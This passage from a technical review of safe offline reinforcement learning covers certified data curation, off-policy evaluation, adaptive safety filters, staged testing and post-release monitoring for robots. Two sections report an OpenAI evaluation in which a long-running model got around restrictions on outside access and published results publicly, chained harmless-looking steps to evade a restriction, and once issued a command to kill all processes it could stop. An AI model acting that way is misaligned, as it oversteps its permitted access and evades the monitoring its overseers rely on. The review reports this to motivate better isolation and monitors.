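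Some of FOCAL's policies also exceeded the limit, despite its clean record. On one navigation task, its average cost over three training runs was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, a spread that large means at least one of the three policies was over the limit. The spread on at least three other tasks implies the same. On the driving tasks, FOCAL earned about the same reward as FISOR but used 70% of the allowed cost, while FISOR used 25%.

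The two sets of FISOR results differ even where both papers used the same task and cost limit. On one drone task, FISOR's cost was 0.55 in one paper and 2.52 in the other. A team that trains one of these methods on its own log should therefore expect a different result from the published one, perhaps with a cost above the limit.

### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (by Haroon and Fleming) picks out the safer runs in a log and trains a policy to imitate them. It needs no cost for each step:

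1. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and says which is safer. A network learns from these comparisons to score states, and each run gets the average score of its states.
2. The labeller checks 200 randomly chosen runs and says only whether each went over its cost limit.
3. The program considers the top 15% of runs by score and tests whether at most 25% of them are unsafe. If they pass, it tries a larger selection, and it stops at the first failure.
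4. The policy imitates the last selection that passed. If none passed, the program reports that it can't certify the data and uses a cautious selection instead.

About 30 of the 200 labelled runs will fall in the top 15%. For a large log, that selection passes only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe.

The program is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe, provided that the 200 runs are a random sample of the log, their labels are correct, and the scores were fixed beforehand. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the simulator or the network.

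Certificates can still be wrong more than 10% of the time. If only 20% of possible samples lead to a certificate, up to half of those certificates could be wrong. For the simulated ant, fewer than 1% of samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong.

The guarantee puts no bound on the cost of the deployed policy, so the researchers measured that separately. The policy met the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, including all four with certified data. On those four, its average cost was between 5% and 35% of the limit. This table gives raw reward and cost for six tasks:

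| Task and limit | Certified | Imitating all runs | Imitating all safe runs | Imitating the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 20 | Yes | 2596, 106 | 2170, 3 | 2124, 3 |
| CarGoal1, 25 | Yes | 15.6, 22 | 10.1, 9 | 8.5, 8 |
| Ant, 20 | No | 2876, 175 | 2871, 6 | 2499, 1 |
| Swimmer, 20 | No | 120, 92 | 119, 37 | 116, 59 |
| PointButton2, 25 | No | 11.7, 67 | 6.0, 33 | 4.4, 28 |
| PointCircle2, 25 | No | 42.0, 159 | 36.8, 44 | 35.8, 87 |

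In the last three tasks, even a policy that imitated only safe runs broke the limit, so clean data isn't enough. In Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well within the 25% target, but the policy still exceeded its limit. This may be partly because mistakes compound in imitation, as Shao describes.

Policies that met the limit on average still exceeded it in many individual episodes. Pooled across all 15 tasks, the upper bound on the chance of an episode exceeding the limit was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for imitating everything. The researchers had to run the policies to get these figures.

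The selected data can be reused with another learner. CDT had exceeded the limit by nearly 50% on the two certified navigation tasks, but when the researchers retrained it on certified selections from the four tasks, it met the limit in all 36 training runs. All the labels in the study came from the simulator's cost function, so nobody has yet shown how well the method works with people's judgements.

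### When the log contains no accidents

All these methods learn what is dangerous from logged violations. DSRL contains many violations, but operators of real systems try to avoid them. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supervisor who stops a robot just before each collision. The last recorded state looks safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle.

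PROCO gives a language model a written description of the safety rule and asks it to write a program that marks unsafe states, with some margin. If the team has a few real violations, up to 100 recorded steps, the program should flag all of these violations. A learned model of the dynamics then predicts the results of various actions, and PROCO keeps the predicted runs that end in a violation as training examples.

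Xue and colleagues report that adding PROCO to several existing methods greatly reduced violations when the log contained only safe data. But PROCO can't account for a hazard that the written rule leaves out, and a dynamics model trained only on safe driving has to extrapolate to predict a crash.

### Built in, checked at run time, or both

A built-in limit lets the policy plan around danger from the start, without sudden takeovers or a recovery policy that leaves the task unfinished. It can also reduce computation. Keswani and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of a walking task in 1.4 seconds with FOCAL, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR, whose policy refines each action many times. The speed depends on both the policy's design and whether the limit is built in.

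A limit built into a policy is harder to check, reuse and change than a separate safety component. An engineer can compare a separate critic's scores with what happened and find its errors, but a policy only outputs an action. A frozen critic can protect a policy that wasn't part of its training, as Zhang and colleagues showed, whereas a built-in limit can't be moved to another robot's policy. If the hospital halves the collision risk it will accept, its engineers can lower a filter's threshold the same day, but they would have to retrain an O3SRL policy. CAPS, CCAC and CDT can take a new limit without retraining, but each exceeded the limit on at least two of the eight Bullet tasks. Later online fine-tuning can also weaken a limit that exists only in the policy's weights.

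A built-in limit alone is reasonable for harms that add up gradually, such as wear on a motor, where one bad episode matters little. For a collision with a patient, an average limit is too weak, and a run-time check on each action is worth the overhead. Training the policy to be safe still helps there, because the check then intervenes less often.

FOCAL combines a policy trained offline with a safety check at run time. The policy generates several possible actions, and a critic removes those it rates as unsafe. FOCAL then chooses the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. The benchmarks tested the policy and the check together, so the results don't show how safe the policy would be without the check.

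If the critic used to train a policy also filters its actions at run time, it gives less protection than an independent filter would. The policy has learned to avoid actions the critic rates as dangerous, so the dangerous actions it still proposes are mostly ones the critic rates as safe, and the filter will pass most of them. Suppose a trained policy proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 steps, and a filter misses 5% of dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, one dangerous action would get through every 20,000 steps on average, but with a shared critic, more would get through. A check based on different data or a different sensor, such as a bumper that cuts the motor, has a better chance of stopping them.

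## Testing before release and updating afterwards

A critic that shares its policy's blind spots can look excellent when engineers test it alone, so at some point they have to test the component and the agent together. That takes more work than scoring recorded cases and can do real damage, so it makes sense to run the cheaper and safer tests first and drop a bad component early:

| Test | What it can show | Result that should stop the release |
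|---|---|---|
| Held-back cases | Whether the component recognises known kinds of failure | The upper limit on the miss rate is too high, overall or for any serious kind of failure |
| Cases from an agent, tool set or simulator left out of training | How far accuracy depends on familiar sources | Too many errors on any left-out source that resembles the deployment |
| Component and agent together, in a simulator or an isolated computer | Whether interventions prevent harm and let the agent finish | No fewer failures than without the component, or many unfinished tasks |
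| Shadow operation, in which the component judges real actions but doesn't act | False alarms, speed and unfamiliar inputs in real conditions | A failure without a timely alarm, or more alarms than reviewers can check |
| Limited release | How the whole system performs in real use | A serious failure that the component should have prevented |

For the second test, a team with logs from four hospitals can train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test once. Suppose the miss rates are 2%, 3%, 2% and 14%. The average is about 5%, but the next hospital may well resemble the one with 14%, so the worst result matters more than the average.

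Running the component and the agent together can reveal problems that don't appear with recordings. Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe, the filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they changed the conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter, but it rated so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The stalling didn't appear in their hardware test, which replayed fixed sequences of actions. The replay continued regardless of where the filter had moved the arm, whereas a live policy has to choose its next action from the new position.

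During shadow operation, the component blocks nothing, so engineers can see both its alarms and the true outcomes, but existing protections, such as a human driver, have to stay in place. Suppose the component flags 400 actions in one month and 12 failures occur, 11 of them after a timely alarm. Only about 3% of the alarms were right, and one miss in 12 is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 34%. The engineers should find out why the component missed that failure before they go further.

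A limited release might mean running two robots at walking pace with a supervisor beside them. The team should decide in advance how many hours to run the trial, because short trials are weak evidence of safety. A hundred hours without a failure is still compatible with an average of one failure every 33 hours.

### Estimating failures from old logs

A shadow log contains records of whichever agent was acting at the time. If the company also plans to install a new policy, its engineers may want to use *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating the new policy's failure rate from the old policy's records. The advantage, according to *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that nobody has to run a possibly unsafe policy to find out how it performs.

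The basic method, importance sampling, gives each logged run a weight. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) defines the weight as a product over the $H$ steps of the run:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The estimated failure rate is the average of $w$ over all logged runs, counting successful runs as zero.

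Suppose a delivery robot passes five junctions. At each one, the old policy took a shortcut with probability 0.1, and the new policy takes it with probability 0.9. Each shortcut has a weight of 9, so a run with all five has a weight of $9^5=59{,}049$. The new policy will take all five shortcuts in 59% of its runs, but the old one did so in one run in 100,000. A log of 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of containing such a run. Without one, the estimate leaves out most of what the new policy will do. If the log does contain one and it ended in a collision, the estimated failure rate is at least 590%. Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate from exceeding 100%, but that single run would largely determine the result.

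The average squared weight is a useful warning sign because it roughly equals the number of logged runs needed to match the information from one fresh run of the new policy. In this example it is about 35,000. It is only about 7 for a 50-step task with two actions at each step, where the new policy chooses one of them with probability 0.6 and the old one chose it with probability 0.5. Off-policy evaluation can therefore be useful after a small change to a policy, provided the old policy sometimes took each action that the new one will take.

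To avoid the long product, *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) weights each state and action by how much more often the new policy would visit it than the old one did. But those ratios are hard to estimate from the old policy's data alone. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, when runs have a fixed length, such weights don't always give a more stable estimate than the plain method. Training a policy on reweighted runs has a related problem. In the example analysed in *Certified Safety Curation*, the range of weights has to grow with the length of the task, however much safe data the log contains.

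Even a log with good coverage can provide almost no information about how a new policy will perform. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructed an example in which an agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical to it. At each step it can continue or pass through one of two gates, each leading to a particular lane. Nobody knows which lane the agent enters if it continues at the first step. The new policy always continues, so its chance of a reward at the end is either 25% or 75%, depending on that lane.

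The old policy took every action at least a sixth of the time and was often in each lane. But it usually went through a gate at some point, which erased the effect of the first step. To tell the two possibilities apart with 90% reliability, an analyst needs 43 logged runs if each run has 4 steps, and 143,982 if each has 24. Seven fresh runs of the new policy are enough in either case.

Jajoo designed this as a worst case, not as a model of ordinary navigation, but it means engineers can't trust an estimate just because the log covers every state and action. They can reasonably hold a policy back because its estimated failure rate is high, but a low estimate isn't enough to justify skipping the limited release.

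### When a test does harm

Fresh runs carry risks because an agent can affect real systems during a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. The model was told to share its results only on an internal channel, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and published them in a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the results and used them. The damage was slight. The greater concern is that a test environment that contained one agent may not contain a more persistent one, because earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions. Teams should check the isolation again for each new agent, keep real credentials and customer data out of the test, and have someone watching who can stop it.

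### What to watch in operation

After release, engineers can no longer compare every verdict with a known answer, so they have to rely on several imperfect signs:

- **Intervention rate.** A sudden rise may mean that the robot has entered a new kind of place or that a sensor has failed. A fall may mean that the policy has improved, or that it has found actions the component wrongly passes.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The share of inputs unlike the training data can give an early warning, especially if engineers record it separately for each building and software version. It won't reveal a change in the rules or a hazard that looks familiar.
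- **Disagreement with reviewers.** People should judge a sample of actions without seeing the component's verdict, including actions that it passed.
- **Incidents and near misses.** These are the most direct evidence of danger, but they are rare and come too late for whoever was harmed.

Finding missed unsafe actions by review is slow. If one in 10,000 passed actions is unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Reviewers can improve their chances by sampling more of the actions that scored just below the threshold. They should also review some low-scoring actions, because the safety component may have given an unsafe action a very low score.

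### Outcomes that blocking hides

A working filter also removes much of the evidence that engineers need to improve it. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions in one month. The filter blocks 1,000, of which 300 would have caused a failure, and passes 9,000, of which 9 cause a failure. The true miss rate is 9 in 309, or about 3%, but the engineers can't calculate it because they see only the 9 failures and can't tell which of the blocked actions were dangerous.

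Blocked actions make it difficult to retrain the component. If the engineers use only the actions that the agent carried out, the share of failures in the data falls from about 3% to 0.1%, and the data no longer includes the dangers that the component already recognises. If they label every blocked action as unsafe, the new training set contains 700 false alarms, and the next version will learn to repeat them.

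In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a simulated navigation task on different mixes of safe and unsafe data. Mostly safe data produced a policy that earned high rewards but often broke the safety constraints, while mostly unsafe data made the policy too cautious. They attribute this to the world model, which couldn't predict costs accurately from unbalanced data. A log from a well-guarded agent will usually contain mostly safe data.

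Where harm would be small and reversible, engineers can let a random 5% of flagged actions go ahead under supervision. In the example, 50 of the 1,000 blocked actions would run, and each would represent 20. If 15 of them failed, the estimate would be 300 failures among the 1,000, give or take about 65. Letting an action run would be unacceptable if it might cause a collision with a patient, so engineers have to try it in a simulator or ask reviewers what would have happened. Teams should keep records from shadow operation for the same reason.

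### Filters that adjust while they run

Retraining can take weeks, but a filter can change how cautious it is from one step to the next. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, added this ability to a latent safety filter. Their method, ACoFi, predicts how safe an action is, then calculates a new value from the next image. If the prediction was too optimistic, ACoFi records the size of the error. It adds an allowance for such errors to the threshold, large enough to have covered a share $1-\alpha_t$ of those recorded so far. After each step it updates

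$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise.

With a target $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a step size $\lambda$ of 0.05, an error beyond the allowance lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious. Every other step raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01, so the changes balance when the error exceeds the allowance on one step in five. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, the share of steps with such errors is provably within $17/T$ of the target after $T$ steps. That is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100, so the guarantee is weak early in a run. It also limits errors in the learned safety value, which isn't the same as limiting collisions.

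Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using camera images. These are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Steps rated unsafe | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha=0.5$ | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha=0.2$ | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha=0.1$ | 19.9 | 0.80 |

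ACoFi was much safer than the fixed threshold by this measure and reached about as many goals at some settings. But with any of the filters, the car reached less than a quarter of the goals it reached without one. The filter's learned value function also determined which steps counted as unsafe, so the safety measure was not fully independent of the filter.

Cao and Bansal show how safety filters can fail when conditions change after training. They trained a world model for a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The safety filter ACoFi compares two estimates from the same critic, and both depended on the world model trained without the slippery zone. The estimates matched, both indicating that the car was safe, so ACoFi didn't become more cautious and the car crashed. The car also crashed with another filter, UNISafe, whose networks produced similar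 outputs to one another.

Their own filter compares the latent state $\hat z_t$ that the world model predicted with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the next image. It uses recent errors $\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$ to set a radius $q$ around the next prediction, up to a calibrated maximum, and takes the lowest safety value within it:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q}V(z).$$

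When the car entered the slippery zone, the error jumped, the radius grew, and the filter steered away in time.

They also ran 480 hardware trials in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received images ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many otherwise failing runs as the best competing filter. Each of its checks took about 40 milliseconds, roughly twice as long as the other filters' checks but well within the robot's control cycle.

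The filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. That is soon enough if the car slides a little before it reaches the obstacle, but not if the first sign of error is the collision. Cao and Bansal guarantee a limit on how often errors exceed the radius, but they offer no formal guarantee of safety. The limit also assumes that deployment resembles the calibration runs, and the filter's own interventions can make the two differ.

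### Fine-tuning on the new situation

An adaptive filter becomes more careful in a new situation but doesn't learn to do the task there. For that, the policy has to keep learning, and some of what it tries will be unsafe.

FOSP limits the risk by keeping the policy that it trained offline and training a second one beside it. At each step both policies propose an action. The program scores each proposal by

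$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\frac{Q_r(s,a)}{R_{\max}}-\frac{Q_c(s,a)}{C_{\max}},$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the estimated future reward and cost, and $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are their largest possible values. It then chooses between the two at random, favouring the higher score. Early in fine-tuning, the old policy can still act where the new one proposes something worse.

Cao and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They used three tasks with obstacles or targets missing from the offline data, and 20 tests per task at each stage. Each cell gives the result before, during and after fine-tuning:

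| Unseen task | Tests with a collision | Tests completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 40%, 20% | 40%, 45%, 65% |
| 2 | 50%, 45%, 30% | 30%, 35%, 60% |
| 3 | 60%, 40%, 20% | 20%, 40%, 50% |

Across all three tasks, the collision rate fell from 53% to 23% after a small amount of practice, but the arm hit something in 42% of tests during fine-tuning. A hospital couldn't accept that rate near patients, so this kind of learning should take place in a staged area with soft obstacles.

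Li and colleagues staged robot failures by remote control for Failure-Aware RL, which keeps its safety components fixed while the task policy learns. They didn't fine-tune the recovery policy because they had too little failure data. Recovery RL also lost little when its pre-trained parts stopped learning. In four simulated tasks, Failure-Aware RL's fixed components cut failed episodes by an average of 43.6% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but still left about 880 to 3,390 per million steps, depending on the task. Replacing Failure-Aware RL's world model with a critic like Recovery RL's increased failures in a ball-kicking task by 92%.

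Li and colleagues' strongest result on the real robot is the 73.1% drop in failures. They also report an average performance gain of 11.3% over their policy's own starting point. Ordinary fine-tuning gained about 15% by the same calculation, so the results don't show that their method learns faster. However, fine-tuning started lower and finished behind their policy on two of the three tasks.

### Access paused and restored

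Sometimes neither adaptation nor fine-tuning is fast enough, and the right response is to withdraw the agent. OpenAI did this with the long-running model that had published its results. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed. Some of its individual steps looked acceptable but together worked around a restriction, so checks on single actions were not enough. OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

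- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole record of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

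The limited release was useful here because OpenAI could stop the model before many people depended on it. The evidence for the new safeguards is weaker. OpenAI gives no miss rate or false alarm rate, and the replayed situations came from the same incidents that prompted the changes. The judgement of low severity is also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

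Tests built from incidents also become less informative with use. OpenAI found that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use, which is a good reason to train against them. After that training, however, a good score mainly shows that the old failures haven't returned. A team that updates its component or agent should keep those cases as a minimum requirement and collect cases that are new to both before it expands access again.
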